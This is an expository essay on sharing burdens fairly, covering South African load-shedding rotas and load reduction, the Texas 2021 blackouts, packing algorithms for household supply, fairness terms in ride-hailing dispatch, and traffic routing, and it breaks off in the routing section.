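Most households have no contract that pays them to accept power cuts. When electricity runs short, the utility cuts some of them off, usually in turn. South Africa has unusually detailed rules for this because of repeated national shortages since 2008. The current rules are in *Electricity Supply* (NRS 048-9, 2024), a code of practice approved by the national energy regulator, NERSA.

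### Blocks, stages and slots

Under the code, each utility divides the demand it can cut into 16 blocks of roughly equal size. A block is a set of feeders, the lines that carry power into neighbourhoods. In an emergency, the national grid operator declares a stage from 1 to 16, which is the number of blocks without power at any one time. At stage 1, the blocks lose power one after another for two hours each, so each block is cut once every 32 hours. Each further stage adds two hours without power per block over the same period.

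| Stage | A block's cuts in 32 hours | Hours without power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One of 2 hours | 2 |
| 4 | Four of 2 hours | 8 |
| 6 | Two of 2 hours and two of 4 hours | 12 |
| 8 | Four of 4 hours | 16 |
| 12 | Four of 6 hours | 24 |
| 15 | One of 30 hours | 30 |
| 16 | Off continuously | 32 |

Stage 16 is no longer a rota, since nobody is left to take the next turn. The code describes it as a controlled shutdown.

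Utilities publish schedules for every stage in advance, so a household that knows its block and the current stage can look up its next cut. Each block accounts for about 6.25% of demand, but the grid operator counts on each stage to cut only 5%. The margin allows for uneven blocks and a few exemptions.

From stage 5 on, the cuts get longer instead of more frequent, because most control centres cannot switch more than four blocks off and four blocks on in the half hour allowed. But when power returns after two hours, so many water heaters need to run at once that demand in a city can jump to 180% of normal.

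*Finding and Interpreting Schedules*, a guide by the state-owned national utility, Eskom, covers an older version with eight stages and gives the same hours per stage. It also shows that a rota can divide those hours differently. Most areas have two-hour cuts at the lower stages, but the parts of Johannesburg that Eskom supplies have four-hour cuts half as often. Switching can add half an hour to each cut, so at stage 4 a household could lose power for up to 30 hours in four days with two-hour cuts, and up to 27 with four-hour cuts. But a cut of four and a half hours is long enough to spoil refrigerated food, while a cut of two and a half hours is not.

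### Moving the cuts around the clock

The code defines equity by when people lose power as well as how much they lose, so one household should not have all its cuts at dinner time while another has them all at 3 a.m. A plain rotation can fail this test. If a utility works through 16 blocks in two-hour slots, three full cycles take exactly four days, so each block would always lose power at the same three times of day. If shortages came only between 6 and 8 p.m., the same four blocks would take every cut.

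The model rota in the code avoids this by skipping one block every four days. The first block loses power at midnight, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. over the first four days, then at 6 a.m., 2 p.m. and 10 p.m. over the next four. After 16 days at stage 1, every block has had exactly one cut in each of the twelve slots. Even if shortages came only in the evening, all the blocks would share the cuts.

The cuts are still slightly uneven because the pattern restarts on the first of each month, before its second 16-day cycle is complete. If stage 1 lasted for a whole non-leap year, four blocks would have 281 cuts each, four would have 274 and eight would have 270. The gap is only about 4%, but the same blocks would have more cuts every year.

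Real shortages are much less regular than this. The South African rota follows the calendar regardless of who actually lost power, so a block whose slots happen to fall on bad days gets no relief afterwards. A rule that always cut off the block with the lowest running total would correct this inequality, but the utility could not publish such a schedule months ahead, since each turn would depend on shortages that had not happened yet.

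The code does require running totals in one case, for large industrial users that have a special role in keeping the grid stable. The operator can call on them separately from the ordinary rota, but it must record the stages and hours for each group and aim to even them out over the long term.

### Exemptions

By default, everyone is on the rota. The main exceptions are commuter railways where the network allows it, bulk supplies of drinking water, refineries, fuel pipelines, and the coal mines and water systems that power stations depend on. Hospitals, clinics, police stations and airports take their turns and need backup power. Control rooms must have a procedure for hospitals and airports before and during a cut, for example in case a generator fails.

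These choices follow from the code's definition of a critical load as one whose loss would endanger the power system or disrupt other public infrastructure. A water pumping station fits this definition better than a clinic with its own generator, though a power cut might do more direct harm at the clinic. The code's summary list of critical loads has no entry for homes where someone depends on medical equipment.

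Every exemption moves the burden to other customers, so utilities must keep a register of exemptions, and financial loss alone does not qualify a customer for one. Some people escape the cuts only because their home is on the same feeder as a critical site. The code calls their demand "unavoidable loads", and utilities have to make up for it elsewhere.

Large customers can often reduce their use instead of being cut off in rotation. A factory that qualifies must cut its normal demand by 10% at stages 1 and 2, rising to 50% at stages 9 and 10, and hold the reduction for the whole emergency. This arrangement is unpaid, unlike the interruptible contracts described earlier. At stage 10, the factory loses half its power throughout and a household loses all its power for 62.5% of the time, so the two burdens are fairly close in energy terms. But unlike a household on the rota, the factory can choose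 what to turn off.

### Load reduction in South Africa

Rotating cuts, known as load shedding, have stopped in South Africa, at least for now. *Eskom makes strides towards ending load reduction* (2026), a report from the government news agency SAnews, records 546 days without load shedding from 16 May 2025 to mid-November 2026. But some areas still have their power cut deliberately under a separate policy called load reduction.

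Eskom uses load shedding when the whole country is short of electricity, and a cut almost anywhere can ease that shortage. When a local network is overloaded, it instead uses load reduction, cutting off the affected areas during the morning and evening peaks. The same areas lose power each time because the weak equipment is always in the same places. In parts of Soweto, a large group of townships in Johannesburg, this has happened twice a day, every day, according to Daily Maverick's *Soweto residents decry ongoing power cuts under Eskom’s load reduction programme*.

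If each of those cuts lasted two hours, a household would lose power for four hours a day, nearly as long as the average of four and a half hours at stage 3 of load shedding. However, load shedding happens at different times of day and ends when the national shortage does. Load reduction cuts power when people cook, wash and get children ready for school, and it can go on for years.

Eskom's reason is that illegal connections and meter tampering draw more power than the local transformers can carry, which can make the transformers fail or explode. Eskom told Daily Maverick that customers can come off the list if they pay for electricity, buy it from registered vendors and stop bypassing their meters.

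Residents object that the cuts affect people who pay for electricity as well as people who steal it. One Soweto resident on a prepaid meter asked what her family was being punished for. A household cannot get its area off the list by paying its own bills, so it can lose power because of what its neighbours do. Residents also complained about poor explanations and unpredictable timing, and some said they preferred load shedding because they at least knew when it would come. In June 2025, protesters in Soweto blocked main roads with rocks and burning tyres.

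The government partly accepts the complaint about poverty. The electricity minister, Kgosientsho Ramokgopa, acknowledged that load reduction is concentrated in poor areas and said "it gives the impression that we are penalising the poor".

Sharing these cuts with richer suburbs would be levelling down. Cutting power to a wealthy part of Johannesburg would make the totals more equal, but it would not take any load off a transformer in Soweto.

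Rotation within the overloaded area makes more sense. If a transformer can carry only three quarters of its evening demand, smart meters could switch off a different quarter of the homes each evening, or limit every home to three quarters of its usual power. This would work only if most of the power went through the meters. People with illegal connections bypass them, so they would keep drawing power while their paying neighbours took turns without it.

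Eskom's plan to end load reduction combines smart meters, small local power sources and wider access to a free monthly electricity allowance for poor households. In November 2026, about 561,000 customers, 27% of those eligible, were registered for the allowance. *Eskom smart meters target load-reduction hotspots* (Moyo, 2026) reports that Eskom had installed 517,872 smart meters by October, about 90% of its target for high-priority areas. Work stoppages, intimidation and safety incidents had delayed more than 122,000 installations.

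The number of customers on the list has fallen quickly:

| Date of report | Share of Eskom's 7.2 million customers under load reduction |
|---|---|
| Start of the programme | 23.5% |
| July 2026 | 8.3% |
| September 2026 | 3.4% |
| November 2026 | 1.4% |

The first two figures come from SAnews' *Over one million customers removed from load reduction as Eskom performance improves* (2026) and the third from Selane's *Eskom load reduction schedule for the rest of September* (2026). The last follows from Eskom's count of 102,551 remaining customers, reported in SAnews' *Eskom recovery powers on* (2026). Seven of the nine provinces no longer have load reduction, and Eskom plans to end it everywhere by March 2027.

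These figures all come from Eskom and count customers taken off the list, not hours of power restored. Households without an account are probably not included. Daily Maverick notes that some Soweto outages are unrelated to load reduction, so leaving the list does not guarantee a reliable supply.

In December 2022, South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled on a third kind of cut. Eskom had reduced the bulk supply to two indebted municipalities, Ngwathe and Lekwa, to their contractual maximum, which was less than residents needed. The court upheld a temporary order to restore the earlier supply. The case was about municipal debts, not overloaded transformers, so it did not settle whether load reduction is lawful. But the residents' complaint resembled that of the prepaid customers in Soweto, since many of them had paid their bills and lost power because others had not.

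### When the turns stop

Rotating power cuts works only if the utility can restore power to one group before or soon after it cuts off the next. Many Texas utilities could not do this in February 2021. Extreme cold shut down power stations and gas supplies while heating pushed up demand, and the grid operator, ERCOT, ordered cuts that reached 20,000 megawatts. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. More than 200 people died in the storm, many from hypothermia.

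The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, investigated the cuts. The cuts were so large that utilities ran out of circuits to rotate. Many other circuits were off limits because they served critical customers such as hospitals or because utilities had reserved them for automatic cuts. These happen within moments if the grid's frequency falls too far, and they are the last defence against a complete blackout. In Texas, automatic cuts had to cover at least 25% of demand.

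As more circuits are exempted from the cuts, each remaining circuit has to spend more time without power. ERCOT later estimated that demand would have peaked at about 76,800 megawatts without the cuts, so 20,000 megawatts was 26% of that demand. If only the reserved 25% were exempt, the other circuits could share the cuts, and each would be without power 35% of the time. If critical customers' circuits accounted for another 25%, each remaining circuit would be without power 52% of the time. If they accounted for another 49% instead, only 26% of demand would be left, and all of it would have to stay off until the shortage eased.

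The critical lists also left out many gas producers and processors because they had not registered. Utilities cut off their power, which reduced the fuel reaching the power stations. In their joint report, the two bodies recommended protecting critical gas sites and keeping the circuits that utilities cut by hand separate from those reserved for automatic cuts and those serving critical customers. Separation makes the system safer but does not create more circuits to share the burden. Utilities can add them by dividing circuits into smaller sections, so that protecting one hospital does not also protect everyone nearby.

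When power cuts stop rotating, people on the circuits chosen first bear nearly the whole burden. In *Frozen Out in Texas* (2021), Carvallo and colleagues compared night-time satellite images of lights from before and during the blackouts. Areas with a high share of minority residents were more than four times as likely to lose power as mostly white areas, regardless of income. Cuts ordered by utilities, damaged lines and the location of protected circuits could all have contributed, and the images can't distinguish between them, so the study is better evidence of an unequal result than of any particular cause.

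On 24 December 2022, freezing weather again reduced the power supply, this time in the Carolinas, and Duke Energy began rotating cuts that affected about 500,000 customers. It had planned for each group to lose power for 15 to 30 minutes. But the automated tool that was supposed to manage the rotation stopped working, so staff had to restore circuits by hand, and some customers lost power for hours.

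Short turns rely heavily on the switching equipment. Rotating every 15 minutes takes eight times as many switching operations as rotating every two hours. Shorter cuts do less harm to each household if everything works, but they leave less time to notice and fix a fault before the next group is due. To manage this risk, South Africa's code requires a municipality to show that it can cut 80% of the required demand within 15 minutes when it has advance notice, and change blocks or restore most of the supply in under half an hour. If it cannot, Eskom takes over and cuts off the municipality's main supply points instead.

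### Packing homes into turns

A South African block contains thousands of homes. With a smart meter in each home, a utility could choose which individual homes to supply, and might then keep everyone connected for longer.

Baghel, Ravsky and Segal-Halevi (2026) treat this as a packing problem in *Time and Supply Fairness in Electricity Distribution using k-times bin packing*. The classic problem is to fit items of different sizes into as few bins as possible. Here the items are homes, their sizes are their demands, and each bin is a group of homes that can have power at the same time without exceeding the supply. If the homes fit into $q$ bins, the utility can supply each bin for $1/q$ of the time.

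Suppose three homes need 2, 1 and 1 kilowatts and the supply is 3 kilowatts. Ordinary packing needs two bins, for example one with the first and second homes and one with the third. Each home then has power half the time.

The utility can do better if each home appears in more than one bin:

| Share of the time | Home with demand 2 | First home with demand 1 | Second home with demand 1 | Power used |
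|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | On | On | Off | 3 |
| One third | On | Off | On | 3 |
| One third | Off | On | On | 2 |

Each home now has power two thirds of the time. No schedule can give all three more than that, because the three demands add up to 4 and so at most two homes can be on at once.

This is $k$-times bin packing with $k = 2$. Each home must appear in exactly $k$ different bins, and if the utility needs $q$ bins, everyone has power for $k/q$ of the time. Baghel and colleagues prove that some value of $k$ always gives the best possible equal schedule, and that this value has an upper limit that depends only on the number of homes. The limit is 2 for three homes, 9 for six and 320 for ten. It keeps growing quickly, so for a whole town the result mainly shows that a best equal schedule exists.

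Finding it is a hard computing problem even for $k = 1$, so Baghel and colleagues adapt simple methods that come close. One, first-fit, takes the homes in order and puts each into the first bin that has room and does not already contain it. The order affects how many bins are needed. With demands of 10, 20 and 11, a supply of 31 and $k = 2$, placing both copies of each home before moving to the next gives four bins, so everyone has power half the time. Going through the list twice gives three bins, so everyone has power two thirds of the time.

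For large problems, this second version uses at most $1.5 + 1/(5k)$ times the smallest possible number of bins. With $k = 2$, this guarantees homes about 62% of the best possible connection time. Baghel and colleagues expect better results if the method starts with the largest demands. Their simulations support a guarantee of about 82%, but they have not proved it.

Connection time alone does not determine when each home loses power. If the utility changed groups every hour in the three-home example, the pattern would repeat every three hours. Since 24 is a multiple of three, the same home would be off at 6 p.m. every day. To prevent this, the utility would have to shift the order from time to time, as in South Africa's model rota.

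### Equal time or equal power

Oluwasuji, Malik, Zhang and Ramchurn introduced the problem of fair load shedding between individual households. According to Baghel and colleagues, the group's methods included quick rules of thumb and slower programs that search for the best schedule, and were tested on data from 367 Nigerian households. The group compared schedules by total benefit, the benefit to the worst-off household and the largest gap in benefit between two households. They measured benefit in several ways, including hours of connection, the amount of electricity and a comfort score.

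On the same data, Baghel and colleagues' packing methods gave the worst-off household more connection time than the earlier methods did. They also ran fast, because the amount of computation grows only slightly faster than the number of homes. Both approaches depend on good estimates of demand.

The packing model also assumes that a home gets no benefit unless it receives all the power it needs. That is reasonable for an electric stove but much less so for a house that could run its lights and refrigerator on a small share of its usual supply. For such a home, a meter that limits power could do less harm than any rota of power cuts.

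Giving homes power for equal lengths of time gives large users more electricity. Suppose three homes need 1, 2 and 3 kilowatts and the supply is 5 kilowatts. Each can have power two thirds of the time, which gives them averages of 0.67, 1.33 and 2 kilowatts. The home with the highest demand gets three times as much as the one with the lowest.

The 2026 extension of the packing work is about how to make these amounts more equal. One way is to keep the smallest home on all the time, the second on for three fifths of the time and the third for two fifths. They then receive 1, 1.2 and 1.2 kilowatts on average. But the homes now have power for very different lengths of time, and they use only 3.4 kilowatts in total, compared with 4 under equal time. The largest home is off most often because it needs the most power when it is on.

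Giving every home exactly equal power can be absurd. If one home needs 0.05 kilowatts and another needs 14, the large home could have power only once for every 280 turns of the small one, even if there were enough electricity to connect it far more often. Baghel and colleagues avoid this by first connecting some homes permanently, usually because their demand is small, and then sharing what is left among the others. They also prove that their limit on $k$ has no counterpart for equal power, because the number of repetitions may depend on how much the demands differ as well as on the number of homes.

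Neither equal time nor equal power is always the fairer rule. A home may need more power because it has a swimming pool, or because eight people live there. Equal time favours both households, while equal power disadvantages them.

### Choosing whose turn it is by cost

A utility can also keep the number of cuts equal and time them more carefully. Suppose a cut causes 20 units of harm in a factory district on a weekday and 5 on a Sunday, and 10 units in a residential district on a weekday and 12 on a Sunday. If the factory district is cut on a weekday and the residential district on a Sunday, the total harm is 32 units. If they swap days, the total is 15, and each district still has one cut.

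This helps explain why a fixed order can be so expensive. In the 2018 study *Optimal Rotational Load Shedding via Bilinear Integer Programming*, equal turns cost 29% more than the optimised schedule. The paper reports this as a 29% reduction, but the optimised schedule cost only 23% less than equal turns.

Cutting the same amount of energy from every zone, about 21,086 megawatt-hours each, was even more expensive. The paper reports a 36% reduction compared with this rule. If that percentage was calculated in the same way, the real saving was about 26%.

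A utility cannot work out from these savings alone how much equality it must give up, because some could come from better timing, as in the factory example, and some from giving more cuts to zones where outages cost less. To separate the two, the utility would have to compare equal turns in a fixed order with the cheapest schedule that still gives every zone the same number of turns. All of these costs are also estimates, which can be uncertain, as the earlier evidence on outage costs shows.

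South Africa's code leaves little room for such optimisation. It treats a schedule as inequitable if some customers lose power at more convenient times than others, so a utility would need a special arrangement to always cut off factories on Sundays. A utility may give customers a regular slot if they prefer one, provided that other customers do not suffer and the utility can still show that the schedule is fair. This edition of the code leaves out wider economic considerations because they would require better meters, legal agreements and more research.

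### When the solver cuts too much

In the wildfire study described earlier, Kody and colleagues applied real data on fire risk and demand to a standard test network. Their program updated its plan as conditions changed, so it could take earlier cuts into account. The choice of fairness rule affected both which lines the program switched off and which places lost power.

One of these rules put heavy weight on the range and more than tripled unserved demand, apparently because the solver cut power it could have supplied. For example, if fire risk forces one town to go without 10 megawatt-hours, a program can reduce the range to zero by taking 10 megawatt-hours from every other town.

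A utility could rule out this result by minimising the largest loss instead of the range, since cutting power to the other towns does not lower the largest loss. It could also find the smallest possible total loss first, then look for the most equal plan within, say, 5% of that. The study's minimum was 13.7% unserved, so the limit would be about 14.4%. That limit would have excluded the extreme plan, but also the milder one that spread the cuts more evenly at 14.7%. The utility therefore has to decide in advance how much extra loss it would accept for a more equal plan.

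## Ride and delivery dispatch

A utility has to share out power cuts only in a shortage, but a ride platform's dispatch software has to allocate burdens every minute. It determines which drivers wait without pay when there are more drivers than passengers, and which drivers take the trips that pay badly.

In each round, dispatch software collects the open requests and free drivers, scores every possible pair, and picks the set of pairs with the highest total score. *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems* (Kumar, Vorobeychik and Yeoh, 2023) describes systems that score each pair by adding the value of the trip to the estimated value of the driver's next position.

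Simpler systems send each passenger the nearest free driver. Suppose Ann is 2 minutes from the first passenger and 3 from the second, while Bob is 4 minutes from the first and 9 from the second. If the first passenger gets the nearest driver, Ann drives 2 minutes and Bob drives 9 to the second passenger, for a total of 11 minutes. Assigning both drivers together to minimize total driving time sends Bob to the first passenger and Ann to the second, for a total of 7 minutes. Neither method accounts for what Ann and Bob have earned so far.

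### Equal hours and unequal incomes

Each trip also determines where the driver waits for the next one. Suppose Ann's first passenger goes a few streets within the city centre and Bob's goes to a distant suburb. Most new requests come from the centre, so Ann is nearer to them and gets them whenever she is free. Bob waits for a rare suburban passenger or drives back unpaid. Although they work the same hours, Bob gets less paid work because of where one trip left him.

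Bokányi and Hannák (2019), in *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality*, simulated a 40-hour week in which all drivers were equally good and worked the same number of hours, and each passenger got the nearest free taxi within a kilometre. They varied the number of taxis and the demand ratio, which is the distance passengers want to travel divided by the distance the taxis could cover in that time. The table gives the Gini coefficient of weekly income, where 0 means equal incomes.

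| Simulated city | Lowest demand | Demand ratio of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 taxis per square kilometre | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 15 taxis per square kilometre | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 25 taxis per square kilometre | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Most trips go towards the centre | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| Most trips go out of the centre | 0.45 | 0.38 |

When drivers are busy most of the time, their incomes are nearly equal unless trips keep taking them away from where the demand is. In New York in 2013, the hourly demand ratio for taxis ranged from about 0.2 to 0.75, so both columns are realistic for some hours. But each simulation held demand constant all week, while demand in real cities varies.

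Where drivers go between trips also affects their incomes. When most trips led out of the centre, average income nearly tripled if drivers went back to the centre instead of waiting where they were. In cities where trips started and ended in the same areas, heading for the centre made incomes less equal without changing the average.

Bokányi and Hannák acknowledge that in their model the differences would disappear in the long run, though this could take considerable time. As a rough illustration, suppose luck typically moves a driver's weekly income up or down by $100, independently each week. After a year, the driver's average weekly income is typically still about $14 above or below its expected value, and their total for the year is about $720 above or below. Drivers with weekly rent or car payments can't wait for the differences to even out. On real platforms, early luck may also affect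 later income, for example through ratings, in which case the gaps may never close.

The simulations also included a running-total rule, which sends the driver within a kilometre who has earned the least so far. It made incomes more equal in every city layout without lowering the average. When trips led out of the centre, it raised the average, because it gave work to drivers stranded on the outskirts.

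### Income in proportion to hours

Equal totals are a poor goal when some drivers work ten hours a week and others sixty. Sühr, Biega and colleagues (2019), in *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets*, proposed that income should even out over time in proportion to hours worked. If $U_i(T)$ is driver $i$'s income after $T$ rounds and $A_i(T)$ is the time they have been available, then for every two drivers $i$ and $j$,

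$$\frac{U_i(T)}{A_i(T)} = \frac{U_j(T)}{A_j(T)}.$$

Because this is a long-term condition, the software can wait for a convenient moment to help someone who is behind.

One study tested its idea on a month of records from a taxi app in a large Asian city, covering 1,462 drivers and 231,268 trips. The app sent the nearest driver to each passenger. Drivers were busy only about 20% of the time, and the lower-earning half received 28% of all income. Part of that gap came from differences in working hours, but hourly incomes were also unequal.

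Sühr and colleagues then replayed the month under other rules. They measured income as the distance driven with a passenger minus the distance driven to the pickup. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of hourly income as a share of the average, calculated from their inequality index.

| Rule | Spread of hourly income | Total driver income | Total distance to pickups |
|---|---|---|---|
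| Nearest driver | 41% | – | – |
| Lowest hourly income chooses first | 7% | −42% | +194% |
| Equal weight on drivers' equality and passengers' waits | 41% | +1% | −4% |
| Weight on drivers' equality only | 95% | −3% | +13% |

Letting the lowest earner choose first almost equalised hourly income, but drivers travelled nearly three times as far to reach passengers. This extra driving accounts for nearly all of the lost income. Drivers who had earned almost nothing gained, while the median driver's income fell by 38%. The balanced rule was slightly better than nearest-driver dispatch on every measure, but it left inequality almost unchanged.

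In the last row, the fairness objective backfired, and drivers with long hours got almost nothing. The program tried to raise everyone to the highest hourly income any driver had reached, including drivers who had since gone offline. A trip worth 10 units raises the hourly average of someone who has worked 10 hours by about 1 unit, but that of someone who has worked 100 hours by only about 0.1. The program could therefore close the measured gaps fastest by giving trips to newcomers. Sühr and colleagues suggest comparing drivers only with others who are free at the time.

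Raman, Shah and Dickerson (2021), in *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling*, got similarly disappointing results with New York taxi data. They penalised the variance of drivers' incomes, and the software reduced it by lowering pay across the board. None of their objectives raised the lowest incomes above their level under a program that maximised the number of passengers. This is close to levelling down, though with only 50 drivers the penalty led the software to serve more passengers, probably because it favoured short trips.

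As an alternative, they left the matching unchanged and redistributed income among drivers. Each driver keeps a fixed fraction of the day's earnings and puts the rest into a pool, which tops up other drivers' pay. The fraction has to be high enough to make work worthwhile, because otherwise some drivers could work less and live off the pool.

### Adding past income to the score

Kumar and colleagues' method needs only one extra term in the score. If $s(i,a)$ is the ordinary score for giving trip $a$ to driver $i$, the new score is

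$$s'(i,a) = s(i,a) + \delta\,(\bar z - z_i)\,R(i,a).$$

Here $z_i$ is the driver's past income as a fraction of the highest driver's, $\bar z$ is the average of these fractions, $R(i,a)$ is the immediate value of the trip, and $\delta$ sets how much past income matters. Drivers below the average get a bonus and drivers above it get a penalty. A second variant replaces $\bar z - z_i$ with $\max\{\bar z - z_i, 0\}$, which keeps the bonus and drops the penalty.

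Suppose Ann's past income is 0.9, Bob's is 0.3 and the average is 0.6. A trip worth 1 has an ordinary score of 1.8 with Ann and 1.4 with Bob. With $\delta = 1$, the scores become 1.5 and 1.7, so Bob gets the trip. Under the bonus-only variant, Ann's score stays at 1.8 and she gets the trip. Bob would get it only if $\delta$ were above 1.33.

Kumar and colleagues simulated 1,000 vehicles in Manhattan over 24 hours. Adding the fairness term made driver incomes more equal under all three central matching methods tested, even among only the settings that kept at least 95% of the original service rate (the share of requests served). The term had no effect when each vehicle chose its own trip, because it didn't change how a driver ranked the available trips. The bonus-only variant generally gave more equality for the same loss of service. The version with penalties could make incomes even more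 equal, but it served fewer passengers.

They also combined the term with a similar one for neighbourhoods whose passengers had been served less often. Of 175 combinations of settings, 15 beat the best existing method on the service rate and all four fairness measures, and all 15 used small weights. This suggests that some fairness may be possible without lowering the service rate, though picking the best of 175 results from one simulated day probably overstates the gain. The simulation also assumed that everyone drove for all 24 hours. A real platform would have to use hourly income, or part-time drivers would get a bonus just for working less.

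Because a bonus does little for a driver who is far from passengers, Makhdomi and Gillani (2024), in *Fair and Efficient Ridesharing*, also direct low-earning drivers to areas where their program predicts more requests.

### Airport queues

Sending the nearest driver encourages drivers to crowd around airport terminals. Amazon delivery drivers reportedly hung phones in trees near pickup points to appear closer. At airports, many platforms instead keep a virtual queue and offer each trip to the driver who has waited longest, much as call centres do with their agents.

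Trips differ widely in pay, however. Castro, Ma and colleagues (2021) report in *Randomized FIFO Mechanisms* that short trips from Chicago's O'Hare airport pay $10 to $20 on average, while some long ones pay about $60. A driver at the front of the queue can refuse a short trip and get another offer within seconds. If each refusal takes 10 seconds, a passenger with a short trip has waited two minutes after twelve refusals and may well cancel before the trip reaches drivers further back who would have taken it.

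Castro and colleagues, one of whom worked at Uber, propose dividing the queue into groups. The software offers each trip to a random driver in the front group, then to a random driver in the next group, and so on. Drivers further back have a reason to accept a poor trip because it saves them the rest of the wait.

In one example, trips pay 75, 25 or 15, waiting costs drivers 20 an hour, and passengers cancel after two refusals. Ten passengers and eight drivers arrive per minute. A strict queue serves only one passenger per minute because drivers at the front decline other trips to wait for those that pay 75. With two groups, the queue serves eight passengers per minute. A driver who leaves the back group without a trip needs another three hours to reach the front, which costs 60. Waiting for the best trip therefore earns 15 after waiting costs, the same as taking the worst trip now.

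Offering every trip to a random driver in the whole queue also serves eight passengers, and drivers earn the same on average. But the variance of their earnings after waiting costs is 500, compared with 75 under the grouped queue. These figures come from a model, and the tests with Chicago data were also simulations. The grouped queue evens out earnings only within one visit to the airport, so a driver who was unlucky yesterday gets no priority today.

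### Food delivery

Delivery platforms have some spare time that taxis don't, because couriers can travel while the restaurant prepares the food. *FairFoody* (2022) uses this time to even out couriers' incomes over a period, and lets them take orders outside fixed zones. In tests with data from a large platform, it reduced inequality with little increase in delivery times.

Assigning orders to more distant couriers adds to their travel. If a meal takes 15 minutes to cook, a courier 12 minutes away serves the customer as well as one 3 minutes away, but rides 9 minutes more for the same order. *Gigs with Guarantees* (2022) objects that *FairFoody* makes couriers work significantly more to deliver the same orders. Measuring income without the time and fuel spent on pickups would miss this burden.

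### Refusals, gaming and the accounting period

A rule that favours low earners gives drivers a reason to make their earnings look low. A driver who earns $160 in 8 hours makes $20 an hour. If they leave the app on for two more hours and refuse every trip, their recorded rate falls to $16 and their priority rises. The platform could count a refused trip as if the driver had taken it, but that would also penalise someone who turned down an unsafe pickup. Sühr and colleagues' replay left out refusals, so it provides little evidence of how drivers would respond.

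Passengers can also reject drivers. Xu and Xu (2020) point out in *Trading the System Efficiency for the Income Equality of Drivers in Rideshare* that passengers can see a driver's name and photo and then cancel for free within two minutes. If some passengers discriminate, software that tries to avoid cancellations will give fewer trips to the drivers they reject. An income-based bonus would partly offset this but would lead to more cancellations.

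A short accounting period forces the software to make inefficient matches to correct small gaps, while a long one leaves drivers with bad weeks they may not be able to afford. Bokányi and Hannák used a week because many drivers have weekly costs, and Sühr and colleagues used a month. A fixed monthly reset would also encourage drivers who are ahead to stay at home until the next month, which a rolling average over the last few weeks avoids.

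### Pay on a real platform

Evidence from working platforms is mostly about pay, since outsiders rarely see how the software chooses drivers. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues at the University of Oxford analysed 1.5 million Uber trips by 258 UK drivers, who had used their data protection rights to obtain their records. In 2023, Uber replaced fares based on time and distance with "dynamic" prices, under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately.

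For the 114 drivers with records covering the year before and the year after the change, average pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07 per hour, counting waiting time but not deducting costs such as fuel. Of these drivers, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts beforehand, and the researchers found no clear difference in their hours or experience. The drivers whose hourly pay rose accepted slightly more of the trips they were offered. Some drivers suspected that refusing trips brought them fewer offers, but the data are not enough to confirm this.

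Drivers also spent more time waiting for jobs, and in most months since 2023 they spent more time waiting than carrying passengers. Uber pays only for trips and the drive to the pickup, so extra drivers shorten passengers' waits at no direct cost to the company, while drivers bear the burden of unpaid waiting.

The drivers were volunteers recruited through a workers' organisation, and may have had more problems with Uber than most drivers. Demand and the number of drivers also changed over the period, so the study can't isolate the effect of the new prices. It also doesn't show whether Uber's matching takes past income into account. It does show that incomes diverged among drivers who had earned about the same, which a platform using Kumar and colleagues' term would try to prevent.

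### The EU Platform Work Directive

About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in October 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Under the directive's central rule, someone is presumed to be an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise (Thoughts of European, *Zero for 27*, 2026).

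The directive also covers automated decisions. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists rights to be informed about the systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect working conditions. None of these rights requires a platform to equalise incomes or rotate poor trips.

Only four of the 27 member states met the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia) on 1 December. The fourth is apparently Lithuania, based on Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About half of the remaining states were still debating bills.

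Where the rights do apply, a driver who gets few trips could ask for an explanation, but one driver's records can't show whether others who worked the same hours got more. Binns and colleagues could make that comparison only because drivers had pooled their data.

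## Road traffic and flight paths

A traffic plan can often reduce total travel time by sending some drivers on slower routes. The delay can fall on different drivers each day or on the same ones. The choice of route also affects people who live beside the road or under the flight path.

### Why the best plan uses a slower road

*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment* (Jalota, Solovey and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two roads. In a version of its example with times in minutes, 1,000 people drive to the same town every morning. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The time on the short road is proportional to the number of drivers, so it takes 60 minutes if all 1,000 use it and 30 if 500 do.

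If drivers choose for themselves, they all take the short road, because it is never slower than the wide one. Traffic researchers call this a user equilibrium, since nobody can save time by switching alone. The plan with the lowest total travel time, called the system optimum, splits the drivers evenly.

| | Short road | Wide road | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| User equilibrium | 1,000 drivers, 60 minutes | No drivers | 60 minutes |
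| System optimum | 500 drivers, 30 minutes | 500 drivers, 60 minutes | 45 minutes |

The even split is best because each driver on the short road slows all the others there. With 600 drivers on that road, the trip takes 36 minutes, and one more driver adds 0.06 minutes to each of the 600 other trips. That driver therefore adds 72 minutes to the group's total travel time (36 of their own and 36 of other people's), compared with 60 on the wide road. With 500 drivers on the short road, one more driver adds 60 minutes to the total on either road.

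Drivers on the wide road are no worse off here than they would be without a plan, but in other networks a plan can make some drivers worse off. *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair* (Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three drivers who each take 5 minutes if they choose their own routes. A coordinated plan lowers the average to 4 minutes, but one driver then takes 6 minutes and the other two take 3.

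### Alternating from day to day

If the two groups of 500 swap roads every day, each driver averages 45 minutes, 15 less than under the user equilibrium. In the three-driver example, each driver makes two 3-minute trips and one 6-minute trip every three days, averaging 4 minutes.

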